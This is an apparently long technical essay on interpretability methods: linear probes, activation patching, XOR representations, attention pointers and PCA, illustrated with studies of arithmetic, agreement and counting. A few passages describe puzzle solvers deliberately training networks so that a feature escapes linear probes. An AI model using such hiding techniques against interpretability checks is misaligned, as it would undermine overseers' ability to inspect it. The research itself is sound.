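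Two of the four attention heads also computed approximate products, so the MLP did only part of the multiplying. A head can do this because it multiplies what it copies by an attention weight, and both factors can depend on the operands. A probe between attention and the MLP might therefore have partly recovered the sum.

The roles of attention and the MLP are more clearly separated in a more recent network. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59 on sequences such as "b = 17, b + 19", where the model first has to look up the variable. The stream entering the last MLP was almost exactly parallel to the sum of the vectors that the second attention layer copies from the two operands, which is the form $f(a)+g(b)$ above. Linear probes for the answer failed on that input, as expected from the argument about means, and succeeded after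 the MLP. When Exoo and colleagues fed the sum of the two copied vectors into the MLP and the output weights, without the rest of the network, these parts alone got 99.94% of all pairs right. The inputs to the MLP's neurons also matched the sinusoids that earlier work had predicted.

Later work has revised details of the 2023 account. Different training settings can produce a different circuit, nicknamed "pizza"; the original is the "clock". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders.

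Multiplication modulo a prime had seemed to need a more complicated mechanism that used every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that impression to the wrong coordinates. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so that $2=3^2$, $6=3^3$ and $5=3^5$. Multiplying 2 by 6 then only requires adding the exponents, which gives $3^5=5$, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the analyst orders the numbers by exponent, the embedding again contains only a few frequencies and the neurons fall into clean groups. As with the color labels in Othello-GPT, the analyst's description of the data had made the mechanism look more complicated than it was.

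### Arithmetic in pretrained language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested whether three language models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers below 100 by the same mechanism as small networks trained only on modular addition. All three models encoded a number partly as a position along a line and partly as angles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, which got 80.5% of the sums right, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 brought the operands to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then built the encoding of the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turned it into a prediction. As in the small networks, the sum appeared after a nonlinear step that followed the arrival of both operands. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication, and the encoding of the sum had a weaker causal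 effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, measured closer to the multiplication in the same Llama model. They gave it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and used distributed alignment search, a method that finds a small subspace of the stream in which a patch changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. For example, patching the month from a prompt about October into "two months after April" should produce December. At the input to layer 18's MLP, patching the month worked over 95% of the time, and patching the number of months to add worked equally well. Immediately after the MLP, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the answer began to work almost perfectly.

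A single layer therefore combined the two inputs, mostly through 28 of its neurons (about 0.2%). Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%.

Llama's MLPs make multiplication easy, because each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\times(u\cdot h),$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and $g$ and $u$ are learned vectors. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, on questions about months, weekdays and hours, one factor responded to the starting point and the other to the amount to add. One neuron's first factor was active when the starting hour was a multiple of five, and its second when the amount left a remainder of 1 on division by five. For ordinary sums such as "6+8=", however, both factors in all 28 neurons responded to a mixture of the operands. Feucht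 and colleagues offer the product as a hypothesis about why the neurons split their inputs in this way, so the evidence for the exact mechanism is good but incomplete.

To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. It adds using periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. It does not add modulo 12 by rotation, although language models store the months in a circle. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 and never a month. Even for questions that Llama answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", this kind of patch revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the MLP had added correctly and the later conversion to a month went wrong.

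Probing for the expected geometry, a circle of months, would have placed this computation too late. At the last token, probes could not reliably find the answer's position on that circle until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the MLP that did the addition, because they tested for the wrong format.

### A feature folded along another feature's axis

A feature can also be linearly decodable at one layer, not at the next, and then again at the one after. BlueDot, an organization that teaches AI safety, built a 2026 puzzle around a network with such a feature. A small sentence encoder converts a text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer MLP uses them to predict eight yes-or-no properties of the text, such as whether it mentions a country or whether it mentions food. The task was to find the property that the second hidden layer does not encode linearly.

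A linear probe for that property, "country", had an accuracy of 0.99 on the first hidden layer, 0.43 on the second and 0.96 on the third. For the other seven properties, linear probes on the second layer scored above 0.97. Each layer of this network takes input only from the layer before it, so the second layer must still have contained the information about "country". A small nonlinear probe on that layer recovered it with an accuracy of 0.96.

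The second layer stores "country" along the direction that it also uses for food. Let $z$ be the position along that direction, with zero at the boundary for food. The sign of $z$ tells whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero tells whether it mentions a country. In made-up round numbers:

| | Country | No country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | +0.5 | +2 |
| No food | −0.5 | −2 |

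Each column averages to zero, so a linear probe for "country" has no difference in means to use. Multiplying $z$ by +1 for texts about food and by −1 for the rest turns the columns into 0.5 and 2, which a single threshold can separate. In the real network, this multiplication raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 0.43 to 0.93. A second analysis of the puzzle used $z^2$, which needs no food label, and reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.487 for a linear probe on the full layer. The food and country labels were almost independent across the 1,500 texts in that analysis, so the network was not relying on a correlation between them.

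The multiplication computes $|z|$, and since $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, the two neurons from the agreement example would be enough to undo the fold. Nobody has shown that the third layer does it exactly this way, but patching a single direction at the second layer flipped the network's later output for "country", so the folded coordinate does affect the output.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim that a network represents a feature linearly, as a direction, is well defined only for a particular model, location, feature definition and dataset. The puzzle illustrates this. "Country" is linear in the first layer of this network but not in the second, so the statement that the network represents countries linearly is neither true nor false unless it specifies the layer.

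BlueDot designed the puzzle to have such a feature, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training produces one. When one solver trained a new model against an adversary that tried to read "country" linearly, the model developed a different fold, whose shape the solver had not specified. The texts that mentioned a country formed two clumps with the other texts between them. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.52 and a nonlinear one 0.97. Producing this fold took deliberate pressure against linear probes, which normal training does not apply.

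The puzzle also invited participants to build stranger encodings. One solver encoded sentiment in two dimensions of $h_3-h_2$, the difference between the third and second hidden layers. The solver placed texts with positive sentiment on a circle, at angles unrelated to any label, and the remaining texts at its center. The circle's average is its center, so the two classes had nearly equal means. A linear probe on these two dimensions scored 0.32, while the distance from the center gave the sentiment with over 90% accuracy.

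But the attempt hid sentiment only within the reserved dimensions. Linear probes still decoded it from the complete layers and from the full 64-dimensional change. Moving the circle into the second layer did not hide it either, since a linear probe on that whole layer still scored 0.93. A feature seems hard to hide in a space that also represents other features, because traces of it remain elsewhere. In a transformer, the change from one layer to the next is what the components in between added, so an analyst who probes component outputs as well as the stream would examine that change anyway.

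### XORs that the model has no evident reason to compute

In all these cases, interventions showed that the model used the newly separated result. Probe scores alone could not have shown this, because language models also make many combinations of features linearly decodable for no apparent reason.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that models often represent the XOR of two features, even where it has no obvious use. The XOR is true when exactly one of the two features is true. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought this very unlikely and tried to refute it in early 2024, but found evidence for it instead. If a model stores two features along separate directions, a linear probe can detect "both" or "either" by moving its threshold, but detecting XOR requires a new direction and a nonlinear step. With $n$ features there are also about $2^n$ possible XORs of two or more of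 them.

Marks tested Llama-2-13B on true and false statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks recorded the residual stream at the final period after layer 14 and trained linear probes on 80% of the data. On the remaining 20%, the probes classified the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains *not*" (whether exactly one of them was true) with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. Marks then shifted the activations for negated and unnegated statements so that both groups had the same mean. A linear probe could no longer detect "not" but could still decode the XOR, so the XOR had its own direction.

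The plain and negated sets had 1,500 statements each, which gave the probes about 2,400 training examples. This is fewer than the stream's 5,120 dimensions, so only held-out accuracy counts. A larger test gave similar results. It used 10,000 texts, each ending with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and the probe had to decode the XOR of "true" and "banana", which seems unlikely to be useful to the model. The effect may vary between models. In a comparable experiment with product reviews on an unreleased model, another researcher got over 90% accuracy for each single feature but at most 75% for their XOR. A probe that detects only whether at least one feature is present would also score 75%, since its answer matches XOR in three of the four cases.

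One explanation is that early layers might compute many XORs in advance because later layers will need some of them. This is plausible for XORs with "not", since negation reverses the truth of a statement and also reverses sentiment. The XOR of "true" and "banana" is much harder to explain this way.

Another possibility is that nonlinear layers produce XORs by accident. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, with each feature equal to −1 or +1, has an output that always contains the product $x_1x_2$ with the coefficient

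$$\frac{|w_1+w_2|-|w_1-w_2|}{4}=\pm\tfrac12\min(|w_1|,|w_2|).$$

With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the coefficient is 0.05. So any such neuron that reads both features writes a little of their XOR into the stream, even if its weights are random. Other inputs to the neuron add noise, but a probe can average over thousands of neurons. One simulation passed vectors of −1s and +1s through ten random ReLU MLPs, and XORs became linearly decodable when the vectors stored each feature redundantly.

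Marks tested the random version of this idea by shuffling the weights within each matrix of Llama-2-13B and probing the shuffled network, and concluded that chance alone was not the explanation. The test is weaker than it looks, because shuffling also destroys the model's organized encodings of the single features, and a random mixture of poor encodings is bound to be poor. Marks leaned toward a less random accidental explanation, in which the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with some combination of the two features, and the probe adds up their signals.

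*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how useful computation can produce XORs as a by-product. Newgas trained a small network on 100 inputs, only three of which were on at a time, to compute whether both inputs in each pair were on. For any pair, the neurons fell into four groups. Neurons in A had positive weights on both inputs, those in B1 and B2 had a positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other, and those in C had negative weights on both. With typical weights, the average outputs were as follows.

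| Inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | Both | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network computed "both" as $4(A+C-B_1-B_2)$. The same neurons also give XOR, as $6.7(B_1+B_2)-13.3\,C$, although training did not reward it. The weights for XOR are larger, so they amplify the noise from other inputs more. This fits Marks's finding that the XORs vary less than the single features. In a PCA of the city statements, "not" appeared along the first direction and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onward.

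The accidental explanations probably account for most of the useless XORs. By a theorem of Forster, a stream needs roughly $2^{n/2}$ dimensions to make every possible XOR of $n$ features linearly decodable. A stream with 5,120 dimensions can therefore do this for at most about 24 features, and a language model surely has far more. XORs of two features may often be linearly decodable, but most XORs of many features cannot be.

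Accidental XORs can also mislead a probe for a single feature. If every training statement begins with "Alice:", then "true" and the XOR of "true" and "Bob" are the same label, and the probe may rely partly on the XOR's direction. On statements that begin with "Bob:", the XOR is the opposite of "true", so that direction pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. In Marks's data, probes for truth transferred well from Alice's statements to Bob's, presumably because the XOR was weak. They transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

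None of these experiments on XORs intervened on the model. The accuracy of a probe for the XOR of "true" and "banana" could rise from chance at an MLP's input to nearly perfect at its output, as it did for agreement in the two-neuron example, even if no later component used the new direction. To test whether later components use it, the analyst has to remove that direction after the MLP and check whether the model's predictions change.

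## How attention uses information that is absent at the probed position

Unlike an MLP, an attention head also reads earlier positions, so a probe on the final position tests only part of the head's input. If information about the class is present only at earlier positions, even the best nonlinear decoder would score at chance on the probed vector, but the head can still move that information to the final position.

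### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head at position $i$ gives every position $j$ up to $i$ a score, and turns the scores into attention weights:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Qh_i)\cdot(W_Kh_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Here $W_Qh_i$ is the query, $W_Kh_j$ is the key, and $W_Vh_j$ is the value. The query and key each have $d_k$ entries. A feature in the query or key helps determine which positions the head attends to, and a feature in the value is content that the head copies from those positions.

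In the earlier example, "The song the ministers admire", suppose the stream at "admire" contains a feature that marks the end of the inner clause, and the query built from it matches the key of the main subject. Suppose also that the attention scores are 4 for "song", 1 for "ministers" and 0 for the other words, and that the value is −1 for a singular noun, +1 for a plural noun and 0 for anything else.

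| Word | Score | Weight | Value with "song" | Value with "songs" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 0 |
| song / songs | 4 | 0.905 | −1 | +1 |
| the | 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 0 |
| ministers | 1 | 0.045 | +1 | +1 |
| admire | 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 0 |
| **Head output** | | | **−0.86** | **+0.95** |

A single threshold now separates the two sentences at "admire", where the stream was identical before the head.

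Different interventions on "admire" have different effects. Patching its stream from one sentence into the other before the head changes nothing, because the two vectors are the same. If erasing the clause feature makes all five scores 0, every word has a weight of 0.2 and the outputs are 0 and +0.4, so the model no longer prefers "is" after "song". Masking the connection from "admire" to the subject gives "ministers" the largest weight, 0.475, and the model then continues both sentences with "are".

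A trained model has a head much like this one. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a 16-layer open model, on sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet". Head 7 in layer 13 has the largest effect on the model's choice of verb. Replacing its output at the last word with an average removed 67% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in the output from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the preference 68% of the way to the other verb. A single direction in the head's values accounted for essentially all of this.

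Yao and colleagues also patched one connection at a time. The connection from the subject had about twice the effect of the one from the preposition "to" (0.38 against 0.18), and those from the articles and "cabinet" had almost no effect. So by the end of training, some information about the subject's grammatical number had reached the preposition before this head copied it to the last word. Probing only the subject and the last word would miss the information at the preposition.

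The model seems to mark the plural and leave the singular unmarked, so the values in the table are probably too simple in treating the two as equal opposites. In Pythia-1B, the neurons that pass number along at the subject are strongly active on plural nouns and close to zero on both singular nouns and words that are not nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-70M, where removing the plural features from a subject produced singular verbs but removing the singular features had less effect.

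### A pointer instead of an answer

In the table, the feature that determined the answer was in a value. It can also be in the query, in which case the probed position contains the feature even though it is uncorrelated with the answer.

After "The song the ministers", the next verb should agree with "ministers". After "The song the ministers admire", it should agree with "song". Suppose one head handles both cases. Let $q=+1$ where the next verb belongs to the outer noun and $q=-1$ where it belongs to the inner noun, with scores of $\beta q$ for the outer noun and $-\beta q$ for the inner one. If the other words have negligible weight, the head's output is

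$$\frac{v_{\text{outer}}+v_{\text{inner}}}{2}+q\,\tanh(\beta)\,\frac{v_{\text{outer}}-v_{\text{inner}}}{2}.$$

With $\beta=3$, $\tanh(\beta)$ is 0.995, so the head copies almost exactly the noun that $q$ selects. If the two nouns are singular or plural independently and equally often, half of the sentences with each value of $q$ need a plural verb. No decoder of any kind can then predict the verb from $q$ alone, and an analyst who sorted the vectors by the correct verb would see no separation in $q$. The verb still depends on $q$, because reversing $q$ changes the verb whenever the two nouns differ in number.

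Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a pointer of this kind in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. The model answers right after a colon. In one example, the story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses different drinks. Its correct answer is tea, the drink it mentions first.

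Prakash and colleagues copied the colon's vector from the second story into the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is correct in neither run. The vector at those layers evidently held something like "the drink mentioned first", and a later head used it to retrieve the drink in that position. Prakash and colleagues did not train a probe for the drink at these layers, but the patching result suggests that the drink's name had not yet reached the colon. A probe for order of mention would probably have succeeded.

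This arrangement makes sense for a model that processes a story before the question. It can't prepare every possible answer at the final token in advance, so it stores each drink next to a label that a later query can match. The usual patching comparison uses two runs with different answers and checks whether one answer replaces the other. Used alone, it would have counted the pointer as a failure at layers 34 to 52.

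Queries and keys can also create a class that no single position contained. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers on three-token patterns in which the last token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). The model sees a complete example and must finish a new one by the same rule. The examples "49 13 49" and "13 49 49" have the same third token, so the streams at that position are identical before the first attention layer. Three heads in this layer use the third token's identity to attend to the earlier token that matches it. Their outputs reflect the rule and are similar for all examples that follow it, whichever tokens those contain.

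To test whether the model used the result, Li and Webb subtracted the average ABA activation at the third token and added the average ABB activation, at every layer. In models trained on at least 100,000 examples, this switched the prediction to the other rule's answer every time. The rule was therefore absent from that position before attention and available as a mean difference afterwards. (Networks made only of MLPs also learned the task and responded to the same swap, so attention is one way of computing such a relation and not the only one.)

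### Matching brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on balanced strings of brackets. Each layer has a single head, which makes it easier to check which connection carries the information. Every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so after "([{" the only legal closing bracket is "}". Predicting it requires the type of one earlier token.

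The basic task had 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 deep. The models had a residual stream of 16, 32 or 64 dimensions and trained on 10,000 sequences. They correctly predicted between 98.2% and 100% of closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening bracket. Accuracy was similar on four harder versions, with up to 40 types and nesting up to 18 deep.

Sharma and colleagues fitted probes to the final layer's residual stream to predict depth and distance. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, and distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values in the basic 64-dimensional model.

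| Test sequences | Depth | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like the training data | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Longer than in training | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| More deeply nested than in training | 0.38 | 0.19 |

They describe both depth and distance as strongly decodable. This is fair for depth in the harder versions, where the probe's $R^2$ was between 0.71 and 0.89, but it overstates the result for distance. The distance probe had an $R^2$ of −0.17 even on familiar sequences, which is worse than always guessing the average. A separate probe identified the type of the open bracket without error on all three sets.

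Next they removed the probes' directions from the stream. Removing depth did not lower the harder models' accuracy. Removing the eight dimensions most closely aligned with distance lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 0.485. With 16 dimensions, the losses were 0.316 and 0.625. Removing random dimensions lowers accuracy more, presumably because they overlap with the directions that hold the bracket's type.

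The attention connection mattered far more. In the second layer, over 98% of the attention weight at a closing bracket went to the matching opening bracket, compared with less than 2% if the head had spread its attention evenly. When Sharma and colleagues masked this connection by setting its score to minus infinity before the weights were computed, long-distance accuracy in the harder models fell by 0.967. Masking a random connection lowered it by 0.014, but this is a weak control because a random connection had almost no attention weight to begin with.

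Activation patching showed that the second attention layer brings the opening bracket's type to the position where the model predicts the closing bracket. One opening bracket was changed to another type, and in the cases where the model then predicted the wrong closing bracket, the original residual stream was copied back in at the position of the prediction. This recovered none of the original behavior when done before the second attention layer, and all of it when done right after.

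Sharma and colleagues point out that the full recovery was guaranteed, because after the last attention layer the prediction depends only on the vector they had just restored. The zero recovery is informative because it means that the stream at that position, as it entered the second attention layer, held nothing about the bracket's type that could restore the prediction. An analyst who dismissed that layer because its input there showed no separation by bracket type would have missed where the model matches brackets.

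The result for depth and distance is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The probes came from the final layer, and if the removals took place there too, as the description implies, the head had already computed its attention weights. An experiment in the appendix tested the earlier step by removing the probes' directions from the queries and keys and recomputing the attention. The weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.778, 0.816 and 0.890 when the removed subspace had 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. So the decoded directions help determine where the head attends, even though the model can do without them afterward. The experiment had no comparison with random directions, and removing any 32 of the 64 dimensions might disrupt the attention, so the effect of removing eight is more convincing.

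Sharma and colleagues also trained the same architecture on subject-verb agreement. Each sentence had a subject, up to three prepositional phrases whose nouns were randomly singular or plural, and a special token in place of the verb. Accuracy was above 99% regardless of the number of phrases. In three of four training runs, masking the second layer's connection from the verb token to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the remaining run, some of the information about the subject's number arrived through the first layer, and accuracy dropped sharply only when they masked the connection in both layers. One of the bracket models had also done its matching in the first layer. The layer where a computation happens can therefore depend on the random initialization as well as the task.

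The agreement experiment supports only the routing part of the paper's argument. A probe for the number of phrases failed badly on new kinds of sentences ($R^2=-12.3$), and the paper reports no ablation of that feature.

### Counting objects in an image

Huang and Chang's counting model has to combine information from many tokens, whereas in the bracket models the missing information was in a single earlier token. The counting model is a standard 12-layer vision transformer with a 768-dimensional stream, and each token can attend to all the others. Its answer is computed from the final vector of an extra token, CLS, which belongs to no part of the image. Huang and Chang made 1,000 images of black squares and rectangles, 100 for each count from 1 to 10, and fine-tuned a photograph classifier on three quarters of them. The model reached 100% accuracy on the remaining quarter.

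Their main patching experiments compare an image that contains objects A and B with a copy from which they removed B.

| Vector moved | Taken from | Put into | Answer changes | Layers where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch with B | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Early |
| Empty patch where B was | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Early |
| Patch with A | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Middle |
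| Patch with A | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Final |

The rows for A are surprising because A looks the same in both images, so its vector can affect the count only because attention has already brought in information about B. The useful information moves from an object's own patches, through other objects' patches, to CLS.

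Huang and Chang took one object patch, one background patch and the CLS token from each image and trained a separate linear classifier on each of the three to predict the count.

| Token | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object patch | Low accuracy | Rising steadily | Above 90% |
| CLS | Low accuracy | Rising sharply to above 90% | High |
| Background patch | Low accuracy | Not reported in the text | High |

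Probes succeed on object patches at later layers than patching does, and on CLS at earlier layers. In the middle layers, a probe can read the count from CLS, but replacing CLS there doesn't change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to CLS from the rest of the image, which would overwrite the replacement. Replacing the object patches in the final layers doesn't change the answer either. After the last attention layer it can't, because no path leads from an object patch to the answer.

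The comparison is uneven for the middle-layer object patches. The probe had to identify one of ten counts from a single randomly chosen token, while the patch only had to move the answer to a neighboring count. Suppose the vector for A held only a yes-or-no signal for whether the image contains any other object. That signal would perfectly distinguish one object from two. But a ten-way probe using only that signal would correctly classify every image with one object and one in nine of the others, for a total accuracy of 20%, compared with 10% by chance.

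Further experiments also suggest that the signal is partial. Huang and Chang took the rectangle's vector from an image with three objects and put it into an image that contained only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2, never to 3, and it also rose only to 2 when the source image had four objects. But when they moved the vectors of two squares from a three-object image into an image with only those squares, the answer rose from 2 to 3, so the tokens probably hold more than a yes-or-no signal. They checked 20 image pairs in all and concluded that the count in these tokens is inaccurate.

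The probe may also have had too little data. Using one token per image leaves only 750 training examples in 768 dimensions. That was enough for CLS, but the signal there was presumably stronger, and a weaker signal is harder to detect with so few examples.

A matched probe would make the same distinction as the patch. It would use the vector for A from the same layer, in images that contain either A alone or A and one other object, with A's shape and location balanced between the two classes and several thousand images. Three outcomes would mean different things:

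- If a linear probe scored near 100%, the middle-layer tokens would hold an ordinary linearly separable feature that the ten-way probe had mostly missed. Patching only the component along the probe's direction would then show whether the model uses that feature.
- If only a nonlinear probe succeeded, the code would be nonlinear.
- If both failed while patching still flipped the answer, the vector would probably hold something like the pointer in the drinks stories, whose effect depends on the rest of the image.

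The first outcome seems most likely because even the ten-way probe was improving in these layers. Until someone runs the matched probe, the experiment shows only that low accuracy on one task can coexist with a strong causal effect on an easier one. This is a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

### Counting, arithmetic and rhyme in language models

*Counting Circuits* (2026) reports a similar movement of information in language models that answer questions about images. Before layer 15, patching the image tokens strongly changes the model's count. From there the effect shifts to the last token of the prompt, where it peaks at layer 23. A probe on the last token at layer 10 would therefore test a position where the count does not yet affect the answer.

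Arithmetic follows a similar schedule. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) restricted how language models do mental arithmetic. They suppressed input-specific processing in the first layers, let the last token receive information from other tokens only in a few middle layers, and confined all later computation to the last token. The models still solved a wide variety of problems with high accuracy. These restricted models compute the answer at the last token, even though its residual stream contains no information about the particular numbers until those middle layers.

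Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found the CLS pattern in text. They asked six open-weight models how many identical items a sequence contained. A linear readout at the final token recovered the count at every depth they tested, and in early layers it gave the exact number 69% to 96% of the time. Changing the count along that direction left the answer the same at essentially every site. In three of the models, however, shifting the count at all the item positions from the middle layers onward moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift in the count. Those models apparently take the count from the item positions rather than from the readable copy at the final token. Neither edit changed the other three models' answers, so the source of those answers is still unknown.

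Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and had them write the second. In the largest models of three families, linear probes could predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the newline between the two lines, but this information had a causal effect in only one model. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching in the newline activations from a couplet with a different rhyme had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the activations at "fright" redirected the rhyme. These two models presumably attend to "fright" when they generate the rhyme word.

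Gemma-3-27B uses the newline when it chooses a rhyme. Around layer 30, patching "fright" stops changing the rhyme and patching the newline starts to, with 63% of completions taking the new rhyme at the best layer. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, three of these heads put at least 95% of their attention on the rhyme word. Testing the heads one at a time would have missed their role, because patching any one had no measurable effect, while patching all five together redirected 46% of completions. When the researchers isolated the route from "fright" through these heads, the figure was 57%.

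## Why a PCA plot can miss a feature the model uses

Two classes can overlap completely in a PCA plot even when they are linearly separable in the full activation vectors and the model uses the difference between them. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. A direction's effect on the output also depends on how strongly later components respond to it, which PCA does not measure.

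### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream at the last token has three orthogonal coordinates. The first tracks sentence length, with variance 100, and the second tracks topic, with variance 25. The third encodes the subject's grammatical number as −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Number is unrelated to length and topic. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the third coordinate has variance $0.5^2+0.1^2=0.26$.

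Let the model choose the verb from the score

$$g = 0.1\,x_1+0.1\,x_2+20\,x_3,$$

with "are" for a positive score and "is" for a negative one.

| Coordinate | Variance | Share of variance | Readout weight | Variance added to the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 100 | 79.8% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Topic | 25 | 20.0% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Number | 0.26 | 0.2% | 20 | 104 |

A two-dimensional PCA plot shows length against topic. It captures 99.8% of the variance, but the singular and plural sentences form one mixed cloud. A linear probe on all three coordinates can classify them by the sign of the third alone. It misclassifies a sentence only when the noise exceeds five standard deviations in the wrong direction, about once in 3.5 million sentences.

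Grammatical number moves the score from −10 to +10, while length typically moves it by about 1 and topic by about 0.5. If an analyst kept only the first two PCA directions, the model's choice of verb would no longer depend on the subject. If the analyst instead deleted those two and kept the third, the model would still almost always choose the correct verb.

If the score is linear and the coordinates are uncorrelated, a direction with variance $\lambda_k$ and readout weight $w_k$ adds $w_k^2\lambda_k$ to the variance of the score. PCA sorts directions by $\lambda_k$ alone, so a plot can show a feature in one model and hide it in another that behaves identically. For example, a second model could store number at −20 and +20, with noise of standard deviation 4, and read it with a weight of 0.5. Ignoring normalization, its scores would be the same as the first model's. But number would now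 have a variance of 416, so it would become the first PCA direction and the plot would show two separate clouds.

The mean-difference direction has a related weakness in small samples. With 1,000 sentences per class, chance would typically make the class averages differ by about 0.45 along length and 0.22 along topic, compared with the true difference of 1 along number. Length varies so much that even this small error makes it dominate the sentences' scores along the mean-difference direction, which classifies only about 54% of new sentences correctly. A logistic probe fitted to the same sentences does far better because it gives the noisy coordinates very little weight.

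### An easy and a hard feature

The variances in this example are made up, but trained networks also give features with equal roles very unequal shares of the variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer MLP to do two tasks at once on lists of 32 binary numbers. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to do both perfectly on new lists.

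Both answers come from the last hidden layer through a linear readout, so both features are linearly decodable there. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%, as Lampinen and colleagues report in their 2025 follow-up. The measure is the share of variance that a linear regression can predict from the feature's value. For a yes-or-no feature with equally common values, it comes to

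$$\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2/4}{\text{total variance}},$$

so a low share means that the two class averages are close together compared with the overall spread.

In a plot of the first two PCA directions, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible influence on the plot because it appeared on the third direction. When the researchers trained networks on more easy features, the hard one appeared on even later directions. t-SNE, a nonlinear method that keeps neighboring points together, did somewhat better when there was one easy feature but had the same problem when there were several.

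Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used the hard feature by shifting the activations along its mean-difference direction, which flipped every answer to the hard question without changing any answer to the easy one. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one because its two classes were closer together. When they kept only the first two PCA directions, the network answered the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard question stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

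Learning order explains part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance keeps growing long afterward, especially while the network is improving on the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had more variance.

A nonlinear feature can also have several encodings that are not linearly equivalent. A network can compute the XOR of X and Y as "either, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These produce different intermediate features, and a network that mixes them spreads the variance over many directions. To capture all of this variance, the researchers gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four inputs its own label and measured how much the labels explained together. This alone did not close the gap between the easy and hard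 features. When they also trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

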